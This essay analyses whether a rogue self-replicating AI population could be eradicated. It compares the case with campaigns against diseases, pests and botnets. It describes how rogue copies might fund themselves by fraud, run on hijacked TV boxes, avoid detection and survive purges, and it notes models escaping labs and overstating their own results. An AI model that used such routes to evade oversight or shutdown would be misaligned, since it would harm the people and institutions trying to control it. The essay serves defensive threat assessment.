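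Hunting down rogue copies can't bring the rate of restarts to zero. A restart would be impossible only if everyone gave up the model, including people who use it lawfully. Otherwise, suppression would have to continue permanently.

If a closed model's weights had leaked to only a few machines, defenders could at least in principle find every copy. But they would have to do so before anyone, human or AI, posted the weights in public, because after that the model would be as hard to recall as an open one.

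### What limits numbers

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, looked for barriers that would keep a rogue population small and found none it considered decisive. METR thought that rogue AIs might support themselves by fraud, get graphics chips despite having no legal identity, and spread across many hidden clusters that authorities would struggle to shut down. In principle, such a population could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. But its researchers disagreed about whether one would grow that large, and the scenario needed several uncertain things to happen together.

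Some of those things have become more likely since 2024. Models now often pass the copying tests, which they used to fail, and some have broken out of real laboratories. Nobody needs to steal a capable model any more, because some can be downloaded. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 when it appeared in June 2026, and Red Hot Cyber's *GLM-5.2 Arrives* (2026) described it as narrowing the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic in cybersecurity.

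Hardware has also become less of a limit, though the change is smaller than one might expect from the number of cheap devices. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices controlled together), infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. According to 量子位, Zhou and Freeman calculated that two million such devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model at once, with 15 devices running each copy.

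That would be a very large population for the branching process, where ten lines are often enough to make extinction unlikely, but each copy would be very slow. At 0.39 tokens a second, a copy needs about 43 minutes to produce a thousand tokens, which is a page or two of text. All 133,000 copies would produce about 52,000 tokens a second. 量子位 gives a higher total of 80,000 and equates it with the output of about 40 Nvidia H100 chips. By either figure, two million hijacked devices would produce roughly as much text as a handful of data-centre servers.

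So the number of copies is a poor guide to what a population can do. A population this slow could persist, send fraudulent emails and keep restarting itself, but it would struggle badly with anything that required long reasoning, such as serious research. METR's scenario of rogue AIs doing the work of millions of people would still need a very large number of proper AI chips.

Splitting a copy between 15 boxes in different living rooms would also make it unreliable. If each box were online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be online together only 46% of the time. Spare boxes could take over from missing ones, but then each copy would need more than 15. Unplugging one box would do nothing to the population, as 量子位 stresses, but it could well interrupt the copy using it.

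Money is a weaker limit when the hardware is stolen. Buying 15 boxes for one copy would cost $825, which the copy would never earn back by selling its output. Running day and night, it would produce about a million tokens a month, for which companies that host models of this size typically charge less than a dollar. But hijacked boxes cost the AI almost nothing, and they can earn money in other ways. *Greedyrat Turns Android TV Boxes Into a Money-Printing Cloud Phone Farm* (Alex.Turing, 2026) describes ordinary malware that makes money from TV boxes, partly by selling the use of their internet connections. One web address built into the malware got enough traffic to rank in the top 20,000 worldwide on a list kept by the internet company Cloudflare.

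A rogue AI could copy that business. It would easily meet Qu and colleagues' condition of paying its own way, because it would spend so little. But it would compete for the same boxes with criminals whose software is far smaller and doesn't need 15 boxes to run.

Identity checks matter mainly if an AI population seeks better hardware than TV boxes. Banks and cloud companies ask customers who they are, and an AI would have to give a false identity. METR doubted that these checks would stop a capable AI, and AISI's tests suggest that obtaining computing power was one of the easier parts of replication even in 2025. Those were tests, though, and a cloud company that finds a fraudulent customer can close the account and delete everything in it.

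Detection is probably the tightest limit on a large population. Google disrupted a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android devices in November 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026). Defenders can evidently act on that scale, but the botnet had passed a million devices before anyone took it down. It also had a company behind it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) reports that the manufacturer Videostrong deliberately developed the backdoor and ran the botnet for profit. A rogue AI population with no common server and no such company would give defenders fewer central targets.

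An AI that carries its weights has a different weakness, its size. Even a heavily compressed model with several billion parameters takes up several gigabytes. According to 量子位, Zhou and Freeman suggest that network operators could watch for unusual traffic, among other signs. TV boxes download gigabytes of video every evening, so downloading the model might not stand out, but a box sending gigabytes to other people's boxes would be much more unusual.

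Zhou and Freeman also recommend holding R₀, the epidemiologists' name for the ratio b/d, below 1. Britain's ban on weak default passwords for household devices helps by lowering b. The AI's slow growth also helps by giving defenders time to notice it. At the invented doubling time of five days used earlier, they would have about 12 weeks before one copy became 133,000.

"Growth without a clear limit" therefore fairly describes the early stages, when insecure devices are plentiful and few people are looking. It describes later stages less well, because a large population is easier to notice, has used up the devices that are easiest to compromise, and gives more people a reason to act. The population might level off well below METR's larger figures and still have far too many members for anyone to remove one at a time.

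### Who improves faster

The easiest way for a survivor to improve is to download a better model. Whenever a company publishes stronger weights, a rogue AI with enough hardware can run them without paying for the training. But the new model is a differently trained system rather than an improved version of the old one, so it may not continue the old one's project, or may refuse outright. An AI trying to preserve its aims would have to check its successor for loyalty, a problem that human researchers haven't solved either.

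Copies can also pass on what they learn. Zhou and Freeman had a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model install AI software on unfamiliar devices over six generations, with each generation leaving notes for the next. According to 量子位, success rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, even though the model's weights never changed. An AI could improve this way on poor hardware, but the model in this experiment got better at only one kind of task. Notes about the quirks of devices would help a population spread, but would probably do little to help it outwit a government.

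The researchers also let the small model consult a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, when it got stuck. This didn't help, because the small model failed to generate useful questions. A population of weak copies might therefore gain less than expected from occasional access to a strong model.

A surviving copy could go further and retrain its own weights. Training takes much more memory than running the same model, which rules out most TV boxes, and the AI would need good examples to learn from and a way to tell whether it had improved. On a few stolen graphics chips, it could probably tune a small model for a narrow skill. That might make it better at breaking into computers, but to catch up with the leading laboratories, it would have to discover better training methods than theirs or some other advance they had missed.

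Current models are not very good at inventing better training methods. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported a test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method. All four were strong models with a budget and no need to hide, so a surviving copy of a weaker model running on stolen TV boxes would surely do worse.

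This could change quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of tasks leading models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take 12 hours. A survivor that can't do research today might run a model that can in a year or two. But the defenders would have advanced too by then, and the third premise depends on the gap between them and the survivor.

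Suppose the best open-weight models are eight months behind the defenders' best models, and the length of the tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every four months. Eight months is two doublings, so the defenders' models can handle tasks four times as long. The table shows how this ratio would change under three assumptions about the survivor. The eight-month lag and the survivor's rate of self-improvement are invented.

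| What the survivor does | Defenders' lead now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old weights | 4 times | 32 times | 256 times |
| Switches to each new open-weight model | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| Improves itself, doubling every three months | 4 times | 2 times | None |

Only the last row fits the third premise, and no experiment so far suggests that a surviving copy could improve itself that fast. The middle row seems much more likely, where the copy becomes far more capable but stays the same distance behind.

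The survivor's being four times behind the best models may not be much comfort, partly because the defenders who have those models don't own the infected devices. A laboratory may keep its strongest model to itself, as Futurism says Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, and the owner of a $55 TV box has no AI guarding it. The box may never receive another security update. Whether a copy survives there depends on how it compares with whoever is protecting that box, and the copy may well be ahead.

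The other reason is that some dangers depend on absolute ability. If designing a devastating weapon takes a certain level of skill, a survivor that reaches this level is dangerous even if the defenders reached it eight months earlier. Eight months of preparation might be enough to fix software but is probably not enough to stockpile vaccines for the whole world.

If a surviving rogue AI gets its abilities from public models, a malicious person who downloads the same models has everything it has except its persistence and whatever it has stolen or learned. Eradicating it would remove one possible user of a dangerous model and leave all the others. If the public model is the main source of danger, better defences or limits on what companies publish would reduce the risk from both people and rogue AIs. The case for hunting the survivor is stronger if it can do something that the public model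 can't.

A halt to AI development would stop the defenders from extending their lead over the survivor. If the leading laboratories stopped while companies kept publishing open weights, the public models would catch up in about eight months at the rates assumed above, and the lead would be gone. If publication stopped too, the lead would stay the same until the survivor made discoveries of its own, which at present looks slow and difficult.

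## What happened when people tried to eradicate diseases, pests and computer worms?

Nobody has had to remove a rogue AI population yet, so the closest evidence comes from campaigns against other replicators, which make working copies of themselves, such as viruses, mice and computer worms. A few eradicated their targets, but most fell short, often for reasons that someone with a good checklist could have spotted at the start.

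Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien of Australia's Bureau of Resource Sciences published such a checklist in 1995. They had goats, rabbits and foxes in mind and wanted to discourage hopeless campaigns. They wrote that nobody had yet removed a well-established introduced vertebrate pest from any continent. Their *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* gives six conditions.

1. Removal outpaces increase at every density, including when few animals remain.
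2. No animals re-enter, whether they wander in, escape from farms or come with people.
3. Every animal that can breed is at risk from at least one of the methods.
4. Searchers can detect survivors at low density.
5. The benefits exceed the costs, and by more than those of continued control would.
6. The public and the law allow it.

If the answer to any of the first three is no, the campaign will fail. The other three help to decide whether eradication is better than control. Bomford and O'Brien also insist on an end date, because a campaign without one is really containment.

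The first condition is hard to meet. Culled herds of feral goats in Australia grow by about 75% a year, so hunters have to kill about 43% of the animals every year to keep the number level. The work also gets harder towards the end. Hunters took 12 years to remove the goats from Raoul Island in New Zealand, which covers only 29 square kilometres, and they spent 1,000 hunter-days finding and killing the last one. Meanwhile the vegetation grew back, and the surviving goats ate so well that their birth rate doubled. In terms of the branching process, the death rate d fell and the birth rate b rose as the population shrank, which is the reverse of an Allee effect.

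Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, notes in a later version of the list that some campaigns need only one operation. A helicopter drop of poison bait can clear an island of rats, for example, whereas hunters have to keep going back for goats. If one operation removes every animal, it doesn't matter how fast they breed. For a rogue AI, the equivalent would be to shut off every machine it runs on at the same moment.

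The fifth condition depends heavily on how much people value the distant future. Bomford and O'Brien imagine a campaign that costs $16 per hectare a year for ten years and then saves $8 a year for ever. If a future dollar counts the same as a dollar today, the campaign pays for itself 20 years after it ends. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the costs are worth about $98 today and the savings only about $31, so the campaign never pays for itself. This calculation leaves out any chance of catastrophe, which is people's main fear about a rogue AI.

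### Three diseases

When the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease was infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last person to catch it naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. The WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, after two more years of searching for cases. The campaign cost about $300 million, a small sum for ending a disease that killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century.

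Smallpox met the conditions unusually well. The virus lived only in people, so it could not return from an animal host. Almost everyone who caught it developed a rash that villagers could recognise from a picture, which made the fourth condition easy to meet. Removal also got easier as the numbers fell. When a district had thousands of cases, health workers could only vaccinate as many people as possible, but once it had five, they could isolate all the patients, trace their contacts and vaccinate everyone nearby.

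Goats became harder to remove when few were left because a dead goat doesn't lead hunters to the others, whereas a smallpox patient could name the people who might be infected next. Hunters have since learned to fit a goat with a radio collar, release it and follow it to the herd. Investigators would have a similar advantage if a seized computer's records showed where a rogue AI had sent its copies, but they would lose it if the AI erased those records.

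Laboratory stocks of smallpox virus remained a danger. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory in the building where she worked. Governments then agreed to confine the remaining stocks to two sites, one in the United States and one in Russia. These stocks have caused no outbreak since, largely because very few people have access to the virus and all of them want to keep it contained.

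Polio has come very close to zero several times. When the global campaign began in 1988, polio was paralysing an estimated 350,000 children a year, and its organisers hoped to finish by 2000. The world recorded only six cases of wild polio in 2021, but there were 99 in 2024 and 52 in 2025, with 31 of the 2025 cases in Pakistan and 21 in Afghanistan (Herriman, 2026, *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*). Afghanistan alone had 42 cases in 2026 by 23 October (Xinhua, 2026, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*), and Pakistan had 11 by 1 December (Herriman, 2026, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*). The total for 2026 is at least 53, after more than $20 billion of spending.

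The main difficulty is detection. Only about one in 200 infections with the remaining wild strain causes paralysis, so 53 cases suggest at least 10,000 infections, nearly all of them detectable only by laboratory tests. By the time a paralysed child reaches a clinic, the virus may have spread several towns away. Xinhua reports that Afghan officials blame this year's rise on refugees returning from Pakistan, where the virus still circulates. Each country keeps reinfecting the other, so neither meets the second condition unless both do.

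Consent has been a problem too. In 2011 the CIA ran a sham vaccination drive in Pakistan while looking for Osama bin Laden. The vaccine was for hepatitis B, not polio, but the episode seemed to confirm rumours that vaccinators were spies, and militants have killed many polio workers. In Afghanistan the Taliban have restricted house-to-house vaccination. Even so, Pakistan has greatly reduced its polio cases from an estimated 20,000 a year in the early 1990s (Xinhua, *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026*, 2026), though it has repeatedly fallen short of eradication.

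The polio vaccination campaign has also caused some outbreaks itself. The oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which vaccinated children can pass on. Where few people are immune, this virus can circulate for months and regain the ability to paralyse. By 2016, most of these outbreaks came from the vaccine's type 2 virus, while nobody had found wild type 2 virus since 1999. Health authorities in about 155 countries therefore switched to an oral vaccine without type 2 within roughly two weeks.

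In 2016, planners treated type 2 polio as gone when it was only rare, and removed the type 2 strain from the oral vaccine everywhere at once. They expected the leftover vaccine virus to die out, but it was still circulating in several places, and children born after the switch had little protection against it. Health workers fought the outbreaks with more live type 2 vaccine, and some of that vaccine started new outbreaks. More than 3,000 children have since been paralysed.

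Malaria shows what happens when a campaign stops a little short of eradication. In 1955 the WHO launched a worldwide campaign to spray the insecticide DDT on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after biting. Spraying only had to stop transmission for about three years, long enough for the parasite to die out in the people who carried it, so the plan didn't require killing every mosquito. This follows the same reasoning as keeping the death rate d above the birth rate b until the last line ends. The plan worked in many places, including much of Europe.

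Sri Lanka came close to eradicating malaria. Cases fell from nearly three million in 1946 to 17 in 1963, but then the government cut back on spraying, and by 1969 there were more than half a million cases a year. That increase takes about 15 doublings, or one every five months. Malaria returned because the government let d fall below b while a few people were still infected, not because spraying had failed.

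Elsewhere the first condition did not hold, because mosquitoes became resistant to DDT or bit people outdoors. The campaign never seriously tried to cover most of tropical Africa, where malaria was worst. In 1969, after the world had spent more than $1 billion, the WHO's member states gave up on eradicating malaria by a deadline. Money for malaria control then ran out too, and India's cases, which had fallen to around 100,000 a year, rose to more than six million in 1976.

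Donors paid for malaria eradication in a way that they hadn't paid for control, but when eradication proved impossible, they stopped paying for either. This history bears on an argument that some people make and Bomford and O'Brien dislike, that eradication should be the goal even if nobody can reach it, because a campaign that aims only for control will lose its funding. A government that promised to remove the last rogue AI might find it hard to keep a large containment force running after admitting that it couldn't do so.

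Sri Lanka got a second chance. The WHO certified the country free of malaria in 2016, after another long campaign.

### Flies and mice

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its maggots eat living flesh and can kill a cow. People fight it by releasing sterile males. A female mates only once, so if her mate is sterile she leaves no offspring. This is one of the rare methods that work better as the target gets scarcer.

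Suppose a wild population has a million females and a million males and would normally grow fivefold each generation. If breeders release nine million sterile males, only one male in ten is fertile, and the population halves. When they release another nine million, there are half as many wild males, so an even smaller share of matings is fertile. The figures in the table are invented, but the American entomologist Edward Knipling used this reasoning when he proposed releasing sterile males.

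| Generation | Wild females, with 9 million sterile males released each generation | Wild females, with 3 million released |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 1,840,000 |
| 3 | 9,500 | 3,490,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 9,390,000 |
| 5 | 0 | Still growing |

To make this population shrink, the breeders need more than four sterile males for every wild one. Above that ratio, the decline speeds up until no wild flies are left, but below it, the wild population grows despite the releases. A shortage of sterile flies can therefore make the program fail altogether, rather than just slow it down.

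The method cleared the United States by 1966, but flies kept arriving from Mexico, and in 1972 the country had 95,000 cases. The United States and its neighbours then pushed the fly south, country by country, until they had to defend only a narrow strip between Panama and Colombia. Releasing sterile flies there cost roughly $15 million a year. Panama was officially free of the fly in 2006, and the barrier held for the next 17 years.

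It failed in 2023, when Panama and Costa Rica identified a new outbreak. The fly spread through all of Central America and into Mexico, causing more than 209,400 animal cases and 2,850 human cases by October 2026, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*. The first U.S. case came on 3 June 2026.

For a while the defence seemed to be working. In mid-August Texas had fewer than six active cases, and a local television station reported that *Texas has held off a major screwworm outbreak* (Conroy, 2026), though it also urged ranchers to stay alert. Nationwide, there were fewer than ten cases in August and September together, according to *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026). Despite these low counts, November brought more than 100 cases, over half of all those since June, according to *Flesh-Eating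 Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* (Charles, 2026). Warm, humid weather had helped the fly spread.

*New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reports that the responders are short of sterile flies, so in some places they may have too few relative to the wild ones. A new plant in Texas should be able to release 300 million a week, but it isn't due to open until April 2027. The US government put its cost at $750 million, as much as running the old barrier for 50 years. The outbreak has also led Texas to restrict the movement of animals in all or part of 31 counties, and in August shelters had to put thousands of dog and cat adoptions on hold.

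The screwworm campaign did not meet the second condition. It had cleared North and Central America but not South America, so people had to maintain a barrier indefinitely to contain the fly at the edge of the cleared region. The campaign was still worthwhile, since ranchers from Texas to Panama had years with almost no screwworm, but the region was safe only as long as the barrier held. Bomford and O'Brien give another example from California, which had 27 successful programmes against insect pests, but 15 of them were against the same species of fruit fly.

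Islands make the second condition much easier to meet. Gough Island in the South Atlantic is so remote that mice can hardly reach it except by ship, which is probably how they got there in the nineteenth century. The mice learned to eat seabird chicks alive, and in 2021 a group led by the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British charity, tried to remove every mouse by dropping poison bait from helicopters. The project cost more than £9 million, according to Science Times' *Gough Island Mice Still At Large* (2021).

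The team spread the bait on Gough Island during the southern winter. In mid-November, monitoring equipment filmed a single mouse, according to *Why did the mouse eradication attempt on Gough Island fail?*, from the secretariat of ACAP, an international agreement on albatrosses and petrels. The RSPB's Andrew Callender told BBC News that there were probably more (*Heartbreak over 'failed' bid to remove Gough Island's mice*). The surviving mice bred and repopulated the island.

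Slugs may have helped the mice survive by eating the bait. Slides by Landcare Research (2022), a partner in the project, show that bait disappeared from the lowlands even where the team saw no mice, and that slugs ate bait after the third drop. Researchers later reproduced the damage to the bait in a laboratory. If slugs ate all the bait in an area before every mouse there had eaten a fatal dose, the mice that hadn't were never at risk, and the campaign failed on the third condition. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The same kind of operation often works, though, and in New Zealand 29 of 36 attempts to clear mice from islands have succeeded.

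A campaign against a rogue AI could easily overlook something ordinary that protects a small part of the AI population. An owner might keep old devices in a drawer, or a backup system might restore deleted copies without the searchers noticing.

The failed attempt to eradicate mice on Gough still helped the island's seabirds. RSPB's *Phenomenal seabird breeding success on Gough Island* describes a season in which the birds bred very well because there were too few mice to do much harm. Birds that live for decades can benefit from even one good season. An incomplete purge of rogue AI copies might similarly give people a few quiet months, and its value would depend on how they used them.

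### Shutting down a network and cleaning its machines

Computer worms and botnets are the closest analogues to a rogue AI population. Many of them depend on a command channel, through which criminals send instructions to infected machines. Police and security companies can take over this channel without touching the machines. Removing the malicious program from each computer has usually been much less successful.

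Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Each day, an infected machine used a formula to generate 250 web addresses and tried to contact them. The attackers could give orders by registering just one of these addresses, so defenders worked out the formula and registered or blocked all 250 in advance. The attackers then raised the number to 50,000 a day, but the defenders kept up apart from two slips in March 2009, and the attackers eventually abandoned the network.

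*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines still had the Conficker worm six years after the defenders took over its command channel. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by only 37% a year. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to disappear. People with infected machines replaced or upgraded their computers more slowly than other people did, so the worm survived longest on machines whose owners were least likely to act.

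Several governments had set up national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected computers and helped those customers clean them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that the centres made any difference. Two North American providers said that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after cleaning up. Some providers may also have seen little point in chasing Conficker, since the worm no longer did anything. But it could still be a sign of trouble, because about 15% of the internet addresses with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also had Conficker.

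Conficker therefore failed the first condition. It also partly failed the sixth, because hardly anyone cared enough to finish removing it. It would also be hard to make people care about the last copies of a rogue AI if those copies did no visible harm.

Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices, is a closer match. It has no central server, and each infected device passes the program on to others. In late 2023 someone, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent an update that replaced the malware with a harmless program. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, though many people had thought the update ended Mozi. Earlier studies had counted around 17,000 in 2022, so the population wasn't much smaller.

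No one seems to be running the botnet. Mohammed and colleagues found no new versions of the program and no new instructions, and the newest security flaw it exploits dates from 2022. The average infection they observed lasted about two days and the median about ten hours. To stay at 12,500, the population must have been infecting some 6,000 devices a day, roughly as many as it was losing, so b and d were about equal. This was probably because the botnet had already infected most of the vulnerable devices it could find, and could spread again only as people reconnected old ones or added new ones. When vulnerable devices appeared on one Pakistani network in September 2025, the number of infected addresses there rose from 4 to 1,014.

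Mozi is the best existing example of a self-copying program that keeps running without an owner, and it gives some support to both containment and eradication. It has survived a purge that reached most of its members, and it regrows wherever it can. But it hasn't improved in years, and the world tolerates it without much trouble. People who want to contain a rogue AI are counting on it to behave like Mozi, while people who want to eradicate it fear that it would keep learning.

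Mohammed and colleagues also noticed a weakness. Only 83 devices stayed active for the whole study of the network's structure, and 71% of the other devices had at least one of them in their address lists. Removing those 83 might do more damage than removing thousands of others. The researchers also suggest filling the devices' address lists with false entries so that they lose touch with one another. A fixed number of false entries, like a fixed number of sterile flies, would become more effective as real members grew scarcer. This could work against AI copies that rely on each other, but not against a copy that works alone.

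Emotet was a botnet that criminals used to install other malware. In January 2021 investigators from eight countries seized its servers, and that April an update sent by German police removed the program from infected computers around the world. By November its operators, or someone else with their source code, were using another botnet, TrickBot, to install a new version. The campaign had cleaned the machines, but it failed because it left people who had a stored copy and a reason to restart it. *Marked for Disruption*, a 2021 study, reports that botnet takedowns in general have had mixed success and that too few researchers have looked at what the operators do afterwards.

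The spying tool PlugX could be removed cleanly because it had a built-in command to delete itself. The US Justice Department says that hackers backed by the Chinese government used a version that also spread on USB sticks. The hackers had abandoned one of the servers that infected computers reported to, and in 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over its internet address for $7. Sekoia and French police then found that they could send the self-delete command from that server. By January 2025 the FBI, with court approval, had used the command to remove PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States.

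The FBI had warrants and had tested the command first, whereas the Welchia worm of 2003 broke into computers uninvited to remove another worm. But the warrants covered only American computers, and France had to persuade other countries to authorise the same operation. The command also couldn't reach offline computers or clean the USB sticks, which could reinfect a computer years later. PlugX therefore met the third condition only for computers that were online and in a country that had agreed to take part.

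Taking over the command channel would probably achieve much less against a rogue AI than it did against Conficker. A Conficker machine waits for orders, whereas an AI copy running on its own hardware can decide for itself what to do next. Investigators should still look for a wallet or server that the copies share, but they would have to remove independent copies machine by machine, which people have been bad at.

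### How a rogue AI population would score

A capable AI might read about the campaign against it, work out where the searchers would look next, and move. None of the organisms or worms in these cases planned like that. Mosquitoes became resistant to DDT because the susceptible ones died, and the mice on Gough didn't know that anyone was trying to kill them. The people behind Conficker and Emotet did plan, which is partly why each side in those campaigns kept having to respond to the other, but people can be arrested, scared off or bored. The biological cases therefore probably make eradication look easier than it would be against a capable AI.

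In another respect, these cases are too pessimistic a guide. A company can send a software update to hundreds of millions of devices within days, much faster than anyone could vaccinate every child on Earth. AI copies with the same weights and harness may also share the same flaws, so one discovery could work against all of them, as the deletion command did with PlugX. But many devices don't get the update. When Conficker appeared, Microsoft had already fixed the flaw it used, but a third of computers still lacked the fix in January 2009, and cheap TV boxes are usually even less likely to be up to date.

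Bomford and O'Brien scored their cases with "yes", "no" and question marks for anything doubtful. They gave feral goats across Australia one definite "no" and three probable ones. The table scores two rogue AI populations the same way. One runs a secret model whose weights have leaked to a few machines, and the other runs an open-weight model. The AI scores are judgements based on the cases above and on laboratory tests, not measurements.

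| Condition | Leaked secret model | Open-weight model | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal outpaces copying at every density | ? | No? | Nobody has measured removal rates for AI copies. Updates can clean many machines at once, but Conficker and Mozi lasted for years on neglected ones. A large secret model needs expensive hardware, which has fewer hiding places. |
| No re-entry | Yes? | No | If no one has published the weights, a cleared world could stay clear. With an open-weight model, anyone who has the file can start again, as Emotet's operators did with their source code. |
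| Every copy is at risk | ? | No? | Searchers can't easily reach offline disks, or computers in countries that refuse to help. PlugX survived on USB sticks. |
| Survivors are detectable at low numbers | No? | No? | Conficker and Mozi revealed themselves by contacting other machines. A copy that stays quiet may give no sign, much like a polio infection without paralysis. |
| Benefits exceed costs | ? | No? | This depends on how dangerous a survivor would be. Removing every copy of a public model's rogue population buys less, because someone can start another. |
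| Public and legal consent | Yes? | ? | Few people would defend the AI, but many would object to searches of their own computers or to losing a model that they use lawfully. |

The open-weight population does about as badly as the goats. Re-entry definitely can't be prevented, and by Bomford and O'Brien's rule that alone would make the campaign fail. Officials could still try to clear a country or a company's network, as Australian rangers tried to clear foxes from a nature reserve. Young foxes kept arriving from outside, so the rangers had to keep poisoning foxes on the neighbouring farms. This cost about $16,000 a year, nearly as much as the $18,000 they had spent on the first baiting.

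None of the answers for the leaked secret model is a definite "no", so trying to eradicate it might be reasonable, particularly in the first few days, before anyone puts the weights online. Bomford and O'Brien note that a campaign is most likely to succeed soon after a pest arrives, while it still occupies a small area and before people get used to it.

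## Can a failed attempt leave survivors that are harder to remove?

A purge can leave a population that is harder to remove than the original, because the copies it misses tend to be the hardest to find. Suppose 9,900 rogue copies are running on cloud servers, where searchers find 99.9% of them, and 100 are on neglected home devices, where searchers find 20%. The purge removes 99.1% of the population and leaves about 10 copies on servers and 80 on home devices. If officials immediately repeated it with the same tools, they would remove only about 29% of the remaining copies. These numbers are invented, but the Conficker worm also lasted longest on neglected machines.

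A failed attempt makes the population harder to remove in the long run only if the survivors pass on whatever protected them. A copy that survives because someone left a TV box in a drawer has no special skill, and its descendants may spread back to servers. The copies may also have identical weights, which leaves fewer differences for selection to act on, but they could still differ in their harness, their instructions about where to spread, or their notes. If one version of the harness tends to spread to TV boxes and another to servers, a purge of the servers leaves the TV-box version to rebuild the population.

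Even then, selection alone is a poor reason to call off a purge. The 80 copies on home devices would have existed anyway, and a world with 90 copies is safer than one with 10,000. The purge backfires in this respect only if the hidden copies do better after it than they would have without it. The equivalent sometimes happens in infections and tumours.

### Killing the competition

When a drug kills the susceptible parasites in an infection, resistant ones can take over the blood cells and other resources their rivals were using. Biologists call this competitive release. De Roode, Culleton and colleagues (2004), in *Competitive release of drug resistance following drug treatment*, infected mice with two strains of rodent malaria, only one of which the drug could kill. The susceptible strain suppressed the resistant one in untreated mice, but when mice were treated, the resistant strain took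 its place and spread to mosquitoes as well as it would have without a rival.

Doctors have long tried to prevent drug resistance by killing every parasite as fast as possible, which is one reason they tell patients to finish the course. Read, Day and Huijben (2011), in *The Evolution of Drug Resistance and the Curious Orthodoxy of Aggressive Chemotherapy*, argue that fast killing leaves fewer parasites to mutate but gives any that are already resistant the greatest possible advantage. A resistant strain that makes up 1% of an infection could grow a hundredfold if it replaced all the other parasites. Chloroquine failed against malaria in Africa because the descendants of a single resistant parasite from Asia spread across the continent, so preventing new mutations in each patient would not have prevented the failure.

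*Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens* (Huijben, Bell and colleagues, 2013) compared strong and weak treatment in two experiments. In one, the researchers injected about 25 resistant parasites into mice that already carried roughly a billion susceptible ones. Some mice then got a full dose of the drug every day for a week, and others got a single half dose. Resistant parasites almost never reached detectable numbers in untreated mice. The chance of passing resistant parasites to a mosquito was negligible after the light treatment and 162 times higher after the aggressive one, though the researchers estimated this from parasite counts and did not expose any mosquitoes. The aggressively treated mice were no healthier, and in the other experiment they had a second bout of anaemia when the resistant parasites multiplied.

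A mouse also has an immune system. Read and colleagues point out that a patient may need only enough drug to give the immune system time to clear the infection. A light treatment would look much worse against something the body could not fight.

### Keeping some rivals alive

If susceptible microbes hold resistant ones back, a doctor who can't cure an infection might do better to spare some of the susceptible ones. *Antibiotics can be used to contain drug-resistant bacteria* (Hansen, Karslake and colleagues, 2020) tested this with the gut bacterium *E. coli* and the antibiotic doxycycline. The researchers put the same small number of resistant bacteria into two vials, then added susceptible bacteria to one vial until it reached a chosen limit. A computer added the drug whenever the mixed vial went over the limit, and gave the other vial identical doses. On their own, the resistant bacteria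 grew past the limit in six to nine hours. The mixed population stayed below it for more than 18 hours in all but one run, even though it started with about ten times as many bacteria.

The benefit disappeared when the researchers halved the limit, because bacteria that sparse hardly competed. Both populations escaped at about the same time. Sparing rivals therefore works only if the patient can tolerate many of them. It also delays treatment failure more often than it cures the patient, since most of the bacteria in the mixed vial were resistant by the end of the experiment.

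Susceptible microbes compete with resistant ones, but they can also become resistant by mutation. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* derives a threshold from these two effects. If there are more resistant microbes than the threshold, competition from susceptible ones slows resistance more than their mutations speed it up, and doctors should keep as many susceptible microbes as the patient can tolerate. If there are fewer, sparing the susceptible ones speeds up resistance.

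Cancer doctors have tried a version of this, called adaptive therapy, on people. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017) report in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* that the standard daily dose of the drug abiraterone controls advanced prostate cancer for a median of about 16.5 months before the cancer becomes resistant. In their trial in Florida, doctors stopped the drug once a patient's PSA, a blood protein that roughly tracks the amount of cancer, had fallen by half. They restarted it when PSA returned to its original level. During each break, the susceptible cells were supposed to grow back and crowd out the resistant ones.

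*Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) reports that the cancer took a median of 33.5 months to progress in the 17 men on this adaptive schedule, compared with 14.3 months in 16 men on continuous treatment. Median survival was 58.5 months on the adaptive schedule and 31.3 months on continuous treatment. The men on the adaptive schedule spent 46% of their time off the drug, and four of them still had no progression after 53 to 70 months.

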